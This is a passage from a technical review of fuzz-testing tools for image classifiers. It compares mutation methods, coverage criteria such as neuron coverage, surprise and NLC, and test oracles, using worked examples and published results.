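These totals depend on how many mutants the fuzzer made, so they aren't failure rates. About 60% of the 1.5 million failures come from CIFAR-100, where the network was weakest, classifying only 74% of the unaltered test images correctly.

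It's harder to tell how many of the failures are real. *FuzzInsight* shows some convincing examples, such as a house number 6 still easy to read after a contrast adjustment but labeled 5 by the network. The paper puts its validity assessment in a separate data package and, in its main results, counts every misclassified mutant as a failure.

The fuzzer will probably produce a fair number of bad images because it mutates its own mutants, so one effect can build on another. If each round added fog of thickness 0.2, the picture would keep 33% of its original contrast after five rounds and 11% after ten. DeepHunter's reference image would prevent this buildup, but it is used to enforce pixel limits, which *FuzzInsight* has dropped.

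The coverage measures may make this problem worse. Under four of the seven measures that *FuzzInsight* compares, the fuzzer keeps a mutant if the network's internal representation of it is less typical of the training images than its parent's was, whether because it is further from their representations or in some other way. An image that gets foggier with each mutation could therefore keep passing this test as its content disappears.

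*FuzzInsight* also avoids CIFAR-10 because critics have found that its low resolution and ambiguous labels make altered images hard for people to recognize. But CIFAR-100 images are the same size, 32 by 32 pixels.

Testers also have to choose effects that suit the task. Rain is a sensible test for a network that reads traffic signs, but not for one that reads scanned forms.

### Moving the strokes of a digit

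Another way to make larger changes is to alter the thing in the picture instead of its pixels. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, do this for handwritten digits with DeepJanus's curve-based drawings. DeepJanus moves the control points at random, while XMutant uses the network's own behaviour to decide which point to move and where:

1. It converts the digit from pixels into curves.
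2. It computes a heatmap that marks which parts of the picture had the most influence on the network's answer.
3. It picks a control point at random, with points near the hot areas more likely to come up.
4. It moves the point a short distance towards the centre of the nearby heat.
5. It redraws the digit and runs the network, then repeats the process until the label changes or it reaches 1,000 edits.

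Chen and colleagues started with 1,977 digits that the network classified correctly. The table shows the share of them that the network had misclassified after a given number of edits. The middle column shows results for a version of XMutant that uses the heatmap to choose the point but moves it in a random direction. Both versions use the same type of heatmap.

| Edits | XMutant | XMutant, random direction | DeepJanus |
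|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| 200 | 77% | 24% | 15% |
| 500 | 96% | 55% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 78% | 70% |

Most of the gain comes from the direction of the move. Choosing a better point helps only a little.

Chen and colleagues then asked ten people to identify a sample of 200 misclassified digits or mark them as unrecognizable. People recognized about 90% of XMutant's images as digits, but gave only about 70% of them the original label. SelfOracle, which checks only how familiar an image looks, accepted about 95%.

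If the sample is representative, XMutant produced about 1,370 real failures and 590 spurious ones from its 1,977 starting digits. DeepJanus produced about 1,380 failures in all, and people judged a smaller share of them to have kept their label. In this case, XMutant's guided changes produced more real failures than DeepJanus's random changes, and a smaller share of XMutant's failures were spurious.

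The result for DeepJanus is much worse than the 93% label preservation that Riccio and Tonella measured for the same tool. Their narrower sample, which left out images the judges disagreed on, may explain part of the gap, but the length of the search probably explains more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people found DeepJanus's failures less recognizable, and less likely to keep their label, as the number of edits increased. If the network misclassifies a clear digit only after 800 random edits, the digit may no longer look much like the original.

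XMutant has a different weakness, which is that its edits can easily turn one digit into another. It aims them at the parts of the image that the network uses to distinguish, say, a 5 from a 6, and people often use the same parts. This targeting is efficient, but it may be why almost a third of the failures no longer matched their original labels.

The heatmaps take extra time to compute, although XMutant still reached failures faster than DeepJanus. A larger drawback is that every task needs its own editable description of the input. Chen and colleagues also tested film reviews, which they edited word by word, and simulated roads, which they described as curves, but a photograph of a dog has no such simple description.

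### Images from generative models

Generative models can avoid this problem because they learn a description from the training images, in the form of a *latent vector*, a list of numbers that the model turns into a picture. Small changes to the numbers can alter an animal's pose, colour or style, which no combination of blur and rotation could do.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares VAEs with two other kinds of generative model within the same search. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, and the one tested, Stable Diffusion, follows a written description.

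The search tries to reduce this number:

fitness = (confidence in the expected label) − (highest confidence in any other label)

If the classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of being a pizza and a 5% probability of being a pie, the fitness is 0.85. If a later picture gets 48% and 50%, the fitness is −0.02, and the search stops because the classifier's answer has changed to pie. Until then, the search keeps the latent vectors with the lowest fitness, mixes pairs of them and adds random noise. When the best fitness stops improving, it doubles the amount of noise. It also keeps each number in a vector within the range seen during training, to avoid unrealistic pictures.

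Generating test images with a model covers a much wider range of inputs than mutating existing images, but it weakens the oracle. With a VAE, the search can start from a real test image whose label somebody has checked, whereas with a GAN or a diffusion model it starts from random numbers, and the expected label is whatever the tester asked the model to draw. If Stable Diffusion is prompted for a pizza and draws something closer to a pie, the test will count the classifier's correct answer, "pie", as an error.

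The search drops any starting picture that the classifier doesn't assign to the requested class. This removes many bad pictures, but it relies on the network under test to check its own test inputs, and it can't prevent a picture from drifting into another class later in the search.

Maryam and colleagues therefore had 364 people assess the results. They found that VAEs and GANs work well for simple images such as digits and house numbers, while diffusion models are better for photographs, where, in the best of several comparisons, they produced 80% more failures that were valid and kept their label. This is still encouraging, because few of the failures that Sinvad, an older VAE-based tool, produced on house numbers were real.

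Using a large generative model to make wider mutations requires compute to train the model and to generate every candidate image before the classifier can process it. Researchers are still developing the approach, for example in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026).

### Limits based on what people can recognize

If pixel limits are too strict for fog and too loose for a forged 6, one alternative is to measure how much change people can tolerate and use that as the limit. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes this, on the principle that a change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the network's either.

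Hu and colleagues matched a list of hazards for computer vision systems to image changes from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a widely used image-editing library. Of 50 changes, 45 could lead to a hazard, and 31 of those can vary smoothly in strength. They tested eight, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and camera-like noise, by asking about 2,000 people to recognize cars in photographs.

They don't measure strength in grey levels. They use a score called *visual change*:

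visual change = 0, if people can't see the change or it improves the picture
visual change = 1 − VIF, otherwise

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure that estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as the picture gets worse.

The experiments gave two limits for frost. A network should be at least as accurate on the frosted pictures as on the originals up to a visual change of 0.84, and adding frost shouldn't make its labels less consistent up to a change of 0.91. These limits are very wide on a scale that ends at 1, and they support *FuzzInsight*'s complaint that pixel limits exclude conditions that people handle without trouble. Hu and colleagues also show altered photographs in which people easily recognize a car but ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier, doesn't.

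The limits are much better founded than a pixel count that somebody has guessed, but a fuzzer can't simply adopt them.

The score means different things for different kinds of change. In Hu and colleagues' examples, a brightened photograph scores 0.507 and a blurred one 0.985, yet they say people have no problem recognizing the car in either. The blurred photograph is well past both limits for frost. Each kind of change therefore needs its own experiment, and each task probably does too, since recognizing a car is easier than reading a number plate. A fuzzer that chains frost and blur would need limits for the combination.

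The score also works only for mutations that weaken the picture or add noise to it, such as blur, frost and lower contrast. It doesn't work for the mutations most likely to turn one object into another, which are rotations, shifts, XMutant's redrawn digits and the output of generative models.

The deepest problem is that the limits describe averages. Suppose people recognize cars just as often in pictures with frost up to 0.84 as in clear ones. Some of the frosted pictures may still be unreadable, perhaps because the car is small and the frost covers it. A few such pictures hardly change the result when a tester draws pictures at random and compares the network's accuracy with and without frost, as Hu and colleagues' requirement intends. A network that is right on 76% of the clear pictures passes if it is right on at least 76% of the frosted ones.

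A fuzzer, however, searches for pictures the network gets wrong, so it will collect the unreadable ones. It would also make almost any network appear to break the requirement, because the pictures it collects are no longer a fair sample.

The limits still help testers decide how strong each change may be. A tester could let the fuzzer add frost up to a score of 0.84, record each failure's score, and show people a sample from each part of the range. If people gave the original label to 95% of the failures below 0.6 but only half of those above 0.8, the tester could lower the limit for that task or report the two groups separately.

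## Whether coverage guides the search to failures

Neural network fuzzers usually use coverage to decide which altered images to keep and alter again. Guo and colleagues, who surveyed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, write that this approach assumes that tests exercising more of a network's behaviour are more likely to reveal its errors. They list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

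### What the criteria measure

A layer of three neurons is enough to compare the main coverage criteria. Suppose each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training images. Image A, a handwritten digit 3, gives outputs of 7, 1 and 3. Image B, a mutant of A, gives 9, 1 and 12.

*Neuron coverage* uses a single threshold, t:

neuron coverage = (neurons above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

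If t is 5, A activates the first neuron, and B activates the first and third. Coverage is 1/3 after A and 2/3 after both.

*k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached) / (k × number of neurons)

If k is 5, each section is 2 wide and the layer has 15 of them. A reaches one section per neuron, or 3 of the 15. B adds only one more, because its value of 9 falls in a new section, its 1 falls in a section that A already reached, and its 12 lies outside the training range.

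*Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside that range. Each neuron has one region below its training minimum and one above its maximum:

boundary coverage = (outer regions reached) / (2 × number of neurons)

B's value of 12 falls in one of the six regions. Strong neuron activation coverage, a variant, counts only the three upper regions, and B covers one of them.

DeepHunter also has two criteria that compare each neuron with the others in its layer. *Top-k coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. *Bottom-k coverage* is the same for the k least active. If k is 1, A and B cover two neurons by the top-k measure, the first and the third, but only one by the bottom-k measure, because the second neuron is the least active both times.

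TensorFuzz looks at all the outputs together. It keeps B if

min ‖a(B) − a(s)‖ > L

Here a(B) is B's list of outputs, s is any stored image and L is a threshold. If A is the only stored image, the distance between their outputs is √(2² + 0² + 9²), or about 9.2, so TensorFuzz would keep B if L were 5. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the network's final scores or the layer just before them, so this kind of coverage can leave out most of the network.

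*Surprise coverage* measures how far a test's outputs are from those of the training images. One version uses a ratio of distances:

surprise(x) = ‖a(x) − a(p)‖ / ‖a(p) − a(q)‖

Here p is the nearest training image to which the network gives the same label as x, and q is the nearest training image to p with a different label. Suppose the network still labels B a 3, p has outputs of 9, 1 and 9, and q has outputs of 5, 4 and 9. The distance from B to p is 3 and the distance from p to q is 5, so B's surprise is 3/5, or 0.6. A tester turns these scores into coverage by dividing the range from zero to some upper limit into buckets and calculating the share of buckets that contain at least one test's score.

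Two other versions replace the ratio. The likelihood-based one estimates how densely the training images' outputs cluster around x, and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The Mahalanobis version measures the distance from the average outputs of the predicted class, and gives more weight to directions in which that class rarely varies:

surprise(x) = (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)

Here μ is the class average and Σ describes how the class's outputs vary together.

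*Latent space class dispersion* (LSCD) is simpler. It is the average distance between the tests of a class and the centre of that class in the training data, averaged again over all classes:

LSCD = average over classes i of (average of ‖a(x) − cᵢ‖ over tests x in class i)

If the centre of the 3s has outputs of 9, 1 and 3, A is 2 away from it and B is 9 away, so the figure for that class is 5.5.

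The table collects the results. It assumes a surprise of 0.2 for A and four buckets between 0 and 2.

| Measure | A alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 33% | 67% |
| k-multisection coverage | 20% | 27% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 17% |
| Top-k coverage | 33% | 67% |
| Bottom-k coverage | 33% | 33% |
| Surprise coverage | 25% | 50% |
| Class dispersion | 2 | 5.5 |

A fuzzer would keep B under every measure except bottom-k coverage. The first five measures don't use the network's predicted class, so B would score the same on them whether or not the network still classified it as a 3.

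When *FuzzInsight* uses surprise or class dispersion to guide a search, it keeps any mutant that scores higher than its parent. It would keep B because B's score of 9 is higher than its parent's 2, even if a thousand stored images were already 9 away from the centre. AFL would discard a comparable input as a repeat.

### Coverage and failures in DeepHunter

In the 2018 preprint, Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven networks under each of six criteria. The table shows the average coverage and total failures across the seven networks.

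| Criterion | Coverage before | Coverage after | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

k-multisection coverage rose by 47 percentage points and bottom-k coverage by only 4, yet DeepHunter found 57% more failures under bottom-k. The contrast is sharpest on LeNet-1, the smallest of the digit networks. There, bottom-k coverage stayed at 49.8% throughout and DeepHunter found 8,600 failures, the most under any criterion. k-multisection coverage rose from 31.4% to 92.2%, and DeepHunter found 1,100, the fewest.

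A tester can't compare two criteria by how much their percentages rise, because a point of bottom-k coverage and a point of k-multisection coverage measure different things. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that coverage is useless within a single criterion.

Speed may also explain some of the differences. Every run had 24 hours, so a criterion that takes longer to compute leaves time for fewer mutants. *FuzzInsight* later found that k-multisection coverage was the slowest of the seven criteria it timed. If this criterion was also slow in DeepHunter, the low count on LeNet-1 may be partly due to fewer tests.

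The choice of criterion did affect how hard DeepHunter's images were to classify. Xie and colleagues took mutants that the fully trained digit and CIFAR-10 networks labelled correctly and gave them to versions of the same networks from early in training. These early versions labelled 94.2% of the mutants correctly when neuron coverage had guided the search, but only 86.4% to 89.1% under the other five criteria. The mutants found under neuron coverage were easier, perhaps because DeepHunter kept fewer of them and so built fewer long chains of changes.

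All 42 runs used a coverage criterion, so the preprint can't show how many failures DeepHunter would have found without coverage guidance.

### Test suites built to raise neuron coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption more directly. They raised neuron coverage on purpose and checked whether the tests got better. They used six classifiers, for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and two networks that steer a car. For each configuration, they did the following:

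1. They chose 100 images at random, with every class equally represented.
2. They altered the images with one of two standard attacks, which use the network's gradient to find small pixel changes that cause mistakes.
3. They added a second goal to the attack, which rewards an even spread of activity across the neurons in a layer. This switches on neurons that would otherwise stay quiet. A weight, λ, set the importance of this goal and ranged from 0 to 100,000.
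4. They measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and compared it with three properties of the altered images.

The first property was the share of images that the network now got wrong. For the steering networks, each of 25 bands of steering angle, 2 degrees wide, counted as a label. The second was how natural the images looked, according to two automatic scores from research on image generators. The third was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible labels, since a set of tests that always produces the same wrong answer reveals little.

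They made 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total. For each property, they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage and counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

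The two strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and mistakes, 0.76 and 0.75, came from one digit network under one attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of zero, the correlation for the same network and attack was −0.67. A tester who relied on neuron coverage could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the threshold, which has no agreed value.

The threshold also determines how much room there is for improvement. Averaged over the eight networks, the unaltered images covered 86% of neurons at a threshold of zero and 1.2% at 0.75. (Harel-Canada and colleagues first scaled each output to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer.)

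Researchers don't agree on what counts as a neuron. Convolutional layers apply the same filter at every position in an image, so a filter could count as one neuron or many. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, which still relies on neuron coverage in 2026, records only the largest response of each filter. Harel-Canada and colleagues list 532,490 neurons for a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network, while Xie and colleagues list 2,570 for a 20-layer network of the same family. The extra layers can't account for a 200-fold difference, so the two teams must have counted differently, and their coverage percentages aren't comparable.

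Every suite in the 2020 experiment contained 100 images. This is a strength because larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and more failures, which can make coverage and failures look related when suite size explains both.

The cutoff of 0.7 is strict, though. On the 56-layer network, five of the eight correlations between neuron coverage and mistakes were between 0.52 and 0.59. Correlations that high would make coverage a useful guide if they held across networks, but the average across networks was close to zero for most combinations of attack and threshold.

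A more serious limitation is that the experiment doesn't reproduce what a fuzzer does. The attack has to balance two goals, and as λ grows, it uses more of its pixel changes to spread activity and fewer to fool the network. The average share of mistakes fell from 65% when λ was 0 to 35% when it was 100,000. Some decline is unsurprising, because the two goals compete. A fuzzer doesn't face this trade-off, because it mutates inputs at random and uses coverage only to decide which results to keep.

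Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the *objective* of a search, but say they don't claim it is useless. They also mention research that found little correlation between ordinary code coverage and the bugs that test suites detect. AFL has nevertheless been very successful with code coverage. A measure can be poor for grading a finished set of tests but good for choosing the next input, as when AFL keeps "HB" in the toy program.

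Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes activate more neurons than others, so an attack designed to raise coverage pushes images towards those classes. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019), however, looked at five coverage criteria on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that many classes had nearly the same coverage. Another 40 had no boundary coverage, so the classes couldn't be distinguished by their percentages. Two classes with the same percentage may still activate different neurons, but the percentage alone doesn't show which objects the tests have left out.

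### Coverage of whole layers

If neuron coverage is a poor measure because it is crude, a better one might still work. Yuan and colleagues argued this in 2023, proposing a criterion called Neural Coverage (NLC) and listing eight requirements for such criteria. Four concern accuracy. A criterion should use a neuron's exact output and account for how neurons vary together, how their outputs are distributed and where those outputs are dense. The other four are practical. A criterion should draw on the training data, run efficiently on graphics hardware, take little computation to update after each test and need no settings such as thresholds.

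NLC is based on *covariance*, which measures how far two neurons move together from their averages. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, or how spread out its outputs are. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC of a layer = (sum of the absolute covariances of all pairs) / m²

and the NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. In the three-neuron example, tests A and B give the neurons variances of 1, 0 and 20.25. The first and third neurons have a covariance of 4.5, which counts twice because the sum includes both orders of the pair. The layer's NLC is therefore (1 + 0 + 20.25 + 4.5 + 4.5) / 9, or about 3.4.

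In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the earlier criteria. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute both the measure and its evaluation.

Their first objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything that the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The result is 62.5 if the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests count, and 100 if 10 and −10 come first, because the other two tests don't count. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

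NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't say that a suite has reached 80% coverage or use NLC to decide when to stop testing.

These objections matter less for a fuzzer, which only has to decide whether to keep a mutant. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide a tool that generates tests. But the rule of updating only on a rise would affect the search, because a new output can raise a neuron's variance only if it lies further from the average than the stored outputs typically do. Like surprise and class dispersion, NLC would therefore favour extreme images over new but moderate ones.

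The dispute over the evaluation matters more for finding failures. Yuan and colleagues judged coverage criteria by arranging test suites from less to more diverse and checking whether each criterion gave the more diverse suites higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage and diversity differ, so this ranking isn't a reliable standard. A criterion could reproduce the ranking perfectly by measuring how varied the images are, without helping a tester find the network's mistakes.

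Testers can also measure diversity without looking inside the network. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues compared the variety of features in a set of unmutated images with seven coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and two versions of surprise coverage. They checked whether the criteria correlated with the faults that the images revealed, in 210 combinations of network, criterion and number of images. They conclude that the coverage criteria aren't adequate for choosing images that reveal as many faults as possible. One of their diversity measures did far better and took less time to compute.

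The study is about choosing from existing images rather than generating new ones, so it doesn't rule out coverage as a guide for mutation. But a fuzzer could use the same diversity measure to decide which mutants to keep, without needing access to the network's neurons.

### Seven criteria with similar results

*FuzzInsight* compares criteria inside a fuzzer. It combines seven criteria with three rules for choosing seeds and four datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The criteria are neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage, the three versions of surprise, and class dispersion.

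After each run, the failing images were measured by every criterion, not just the one that guided the search. The table shows three of these measurements for CIFAR-100.

| Guiding criterion | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test images) | 44.9% | 61.9% | 2.0% |
| Neuron | 63.1% | 74.9% | 15.8% |
| k-multisection | 63.7% | 75.8% | 17.1% |
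| Boundary | 65.3% | 78.1% | 21.5% |
| Surprise, likelihood | 65.6% | 78.9% | 22.7% |
| Surprise, distance ratio | 65.9% | 79.4% | 23.6% |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 62.4% | 75.4% | 16.5% |
| Class dispersion | 66.2% | 79.8% | 24.4% |

*FuzzInsight* presents the similarity as good news, because a tester can use a cheap criterion and get the others almost for free.

The same figures also give reason to doubt that coverage steers the search. If it did, a fuzzer that keeps images because they raise neuron coverage should reach higher neuron coverage than one that ignores it. On MNIST and GTSRB, neuron coverage ended up lower when it guided the fuzzer than when any of the other six criteria did. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, it was second lowest. Class dispersion, which doesn't count neurons, led to the highest neuron coverage on three of the four datasets.

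This may be partly because the paper measured only the failing images. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage may have stored other images that activated more neurons but didn't fool the network. Some criteria may also have produced larger sets of failures, and a larger set tends to have higher coverage. Even so, there is little sign in the figures that each criterion led the fuzzer to different kinds of images.

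Surprise coverage produced an odder result, with the failing images covering less than the original test images. On SVHN, the original images covered 85.9% of the buckets for the distance-ratio version, and the network labelled about 93% of those images correctly. The failing images covered only 47.9% to 60.9%, depending on the guiding criterion. On GTSRB, coverage was 84.7% for the original images and 45.2% to 60.7% for the failures. A likely reason is that mutation pushed many images into the same part of the surprise range and left the low-surprise buckets empty.

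The criteria differed far more in running time. Class dispersion took between 112 and 146 minutes per dataset, and the likelihood and Mahalanobis versions of surprise took only slightly longer on average. These criteria use only the final layer. Neuron coverage took about 3 hours on MNIST's small network and 40 hours on CIFAR-100's much larger one. k-multisection coverage, with 1,500 sections per neuron, took 6 days, 11 hours and 54 minutes on CIFAR-100.

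On CIFAR-100, a run with k-multisection coverage took about 74 times as long as one with class dispersion. To justify the extra time, k-multisection coverage would have to find about 74 times as many useful failures per iteration. Nothing in *FuzzInsight*'s results suggests a difference that large. The paper reports that the choice of criterion alone had little effect on how much the networks improved after retraining with the failures.

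All 84 configurations used a criterion. Similar results across the seven criteria could mean that they all guide the search well, or that none of them does and the fog, blur and contrast changes alone produce the failures. An eighth set of runs, in which the fuzzer kept mutants at random, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Guided against random mutation

Odena and Goodfellow did run TensorFuzz against random search, in three experiments.

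| What the search was looking for | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation ending in "not a number" in a digit classifier | Found in all 10 runs | Not found in 10 runs |
| Digits that a 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy label differently | Found for 70% of starting images | None found |
| Ten banned words in the output of a text generator | 6 words | 1 word |

The first experiment used a classifier deliberately trained with a badly written formula, so that rare inputs would cause an arithmetic error. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in MNIST triggered the error. Random search tried 100,000 samples without finding it.

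The second experiment compared a network with a copy whose numbers were rounded from 32 bits to 16, as engineers do to make networks run faster on phones. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then looked for disagreements while changing no pixel by more than 0.4 of the full range. Random search, given the same number of mutations, found nothing new. In the third, both tools ran for 24 hours, and both also made the text generator repeat words.

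These large differences are the best evidence that guidance can help. Numerical errors are also the faults most like crashes in ordinary software, because they are rare, easy to recognise and probably impossible to reach in one random step.

It's less clear that coverage made the difference. TensorFuzz uses coverage to choose which mutants to keep and mutate again. Odena and Goodfellow say only that their random search drew samples from the corpus. If it always started from the original images, it could add noise to each sample only once, while TensorFuzz could add it repeatedly. Repeated noise might eventually produce a "not a number" even if the fuzzer chose its mutants at random.

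DeepHunter's run on ResNet-20 under neuron coverage was the only one with no reported failures. Once DeepHunter stopped storing new images, that run was close to a random search around a fixed pool. This is a strong argument for building on earlier mutants, but it doesn't show whether DeepHunter picked the right ones.

Neither of TensorFuzz's image experiments looked for ordinary wrong labels. The closer one looked for disagreements between two copies of a network, where at least one copy must be wrong if the digit is still readable. But wrong labels are much more common than the faults either experiment looked for, especially with fog or blur, so random search is more likely to find them and coverage guidance helps less.

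Wei and colleagues made a closer comparison on networks that read program code, running CoCoFuzzing both with neuron coverage as a guide and with the same ten mutations chosen at random. Both versions found errors that the original tests had missed. The guided version lowered the networks' scores further, although its neuron coverage was only slightly higher. The two versions may not have produced the same number of mutants, which could explain some of the guided version's advantage.

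Guides other than coverage have done better on equal terms. The guided search in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, XMutant's heatmaps and Zhi and colleagues' small-margin starting images all led to many more failures than random choices did. All three use information about the network's decision. That information is more like the feedback AFL gets from "HB" in the toy program than the activation of a previously inactive neuron is.

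Coverage may lead to different failures, which a count of failures wouldn't show. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) offers some support for this. It reports that retraining a network on gradient-based attacks doesn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover, so the two groups of failures must differ in some way. But coverage may not be the reason, because coverage-driven tools also search differently from gradient-based attacks. Random mutation without coverage guidance might uncover the same defects.

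A fair test would take DeepHunter and change only the step that decides what to keep. One version would keep a batch when coverage rises, and the other would keep batches at random at the same average rate, so that chains of mutations grow about equally long. Both would use the same starting images, mutations and limits, and people would check a sample of the failures from each. The versions need to be compared on the same number of mutants and, separately, on the same number of hours. Random selection takes almost no time to compute, so a coverage criterion that finds more failures per mutant could still find fewer per hour.

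## Deciding what counts as a failure and what failures are worth

Any count of failures depends on the oracle. An ordinary fuzzer can rely on crashes. Designers of network fuzzers have tried five substitutes, which need different things and make different mistakes:

| A test fails if | What the tester needs | What the rule misses | False or trivial alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label changes after a mutation | A correctly labelled seed and harmless mutations | Mistakes on images unlike any seed | Mutants that now show something else |
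| Several networks disagree | Other networks for the same task | Mistakes that the networks share | Unreadable images |
| A network and its rounded copy disagree | Both versions | Mistakes that both versions make | Images that were already a near tie |
| A calculation ends in "not a number" | Checks inside the network | All ordinary wrong labels | Errors on images the product will never meet |
| The output breaks a written specification | Exact limits on inputs and outputs | Anything outside those limits | Violations of badly chosen limits |

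### The same label before and after

DeepHunter's rule that a mutant must keep its seed's label requires little labelling, because one labelled photograph supplies the expected answer for thousands of mutants. However, every invalid mutant can produce a spurious failure.

Even with perfect mutations, the rule would miss many mistakes. DeepHunter and *FuzzInsight* start only from images that the network already labels correctly, so they search near inputs it already handles. If the collection contains no snow-covered road signs, rotating and blurring images of clean signs won't produce any.

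The rule also doesn't account for confidence, so a test passes even if the probability of the right label falls from 97% to 51%. It counts all wrong labels equally, although mistaking one breed of dog for another matters much less than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, the tester has to decide how large a change counts as a failure.

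### Networks that disagree

Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task, a method called *differential testing*. It starts with an image on which the networks agree and uses gradients to find pixel changes that push one network towards a different answer while the others keep theirs. As Xie and colleagues note, this requires several networks, whereas DeepTest can look for errors in a single network by comparing a car's behaviour across altered images.

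Nobody has to label the image, and the mutation may even change its meaning, as long as the result is recognizable. If a 5 has turned into a clear 6 and one network classifies it as a 5 and another as a 6, one of them is still wrong.

Comparing networks misses the mistakes they share, and networks trained on similar photographs may make the same mistakes. Suppose two networks each mislabel 10% of the mutants, giving the same wrong answer on half of those and being wrong alone on the rest. They disagree on 10% of the mutants and are wrong together on another 5%, so the comparison misses a third of the images that at least one network got wrong. It also doesn't show which network is wrong. A majority vote among three networks would mark the one that disagrees as wrong, even when it is the only one that is right.

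### A network and its rounded copy

*Quantization* rounds a network's numbers to fewer bits. The original network and the rounded copy share nearly all their mistakes, so comparing them reveals little about wrong labels in general, but it is a good way to look for errors caused by the rounding.

TensorFuzz found nearby disagreements for about 70% of the digits it tried. Odena and Goodfellow limited how far each pixel could change because they considered disagreements about meaningless pictures less interesting. Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes within this limit can turn one digit into another, but that doesn't matter for this oracle, which checks only for disagreement.

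The 70% figure is less alarming than it seems, because rounding can change the result of a near tie. Suppose the 32-bit network scores an altered digit 2.3014 for "8" and 2.3012 for "3". Between 2 and 4, standard 16-bit numbers are about 0.002 apart, so both scores round to 2.30078. Software often breaks ties by choosing the label listed first, so the 16-bit copy would classify the digit as "3" instead of "8".

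A search that can approach the border between two labels will probably find such ties for almost any pair of slightly different networks. The 70% figure shows that disagreements exist near most digits, but it doesn't measure how often users would meet one. The 10,000 test images are a better guide to that. The networks disagreed on none of them, so the true rate on similar digits is probably below 0.03%.

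Xie and colleagues ran images that DeepHunter had generated for seven 32-bit networks on copies with rounded weights, rather than searching for disagreements directly. They rounded a random 1% or 50% of the weights in some copies, averaging those results over five random choices, and rounded all the weights in others. The images DeepHunter started from had revealed no differences. The table shows the lowest and highest number of generated images that exposed an error in the copy, across the six coverage criteria.

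| Network | 1% of weights rounded | 50% rounded | All rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 9–63 | 43–141 | 36–164 |
| LeNet-4 | 9–39 | 31–84 | 25–85 |
| LeNet-5 | 2–16 | 22–91 | 23–100 |
| ResNet-20 | 0–15 | 0–62 | 0–71 |
| VGG-16 | 1–11 | 3–48 | 5–52 |
| MobileNet | 33–89 | 400–1,198 | 435–1,113 |
| ResNet-50 | 6–22 | 11,805–58,796 | 11,793–58,747 |

Rounding more weights sometimes led to slightly fewer errors. Xie and colleagues suggest that the losses of precision may partly cancel out.

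ResNet-50 stands out because its count jumps from at most 22 to tens of thousands once half the weights are rounded, while rounding the other half makes almost no difference. The rounding probably damaged some values that the model uses for nearly every image, such as very small ones that become zero when stored in 16 bits. Near ties are unlikely to explain the jump.

Testing only the original network would have missed this problem. DeepHunter found at most 9,700 mislabelled images on the original ResNet-50 under any criterion, so most of the 58,747 errors in the copy must have been on images that the original labelled correctly.

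### Calculations that break down

A NaN ("not a number") result is an error whatever the image shows, so a fuzzer looking for NaNs needs no label, second network or limit on its mutations. The tester only has to add checks for NaNs to the network's calculations.

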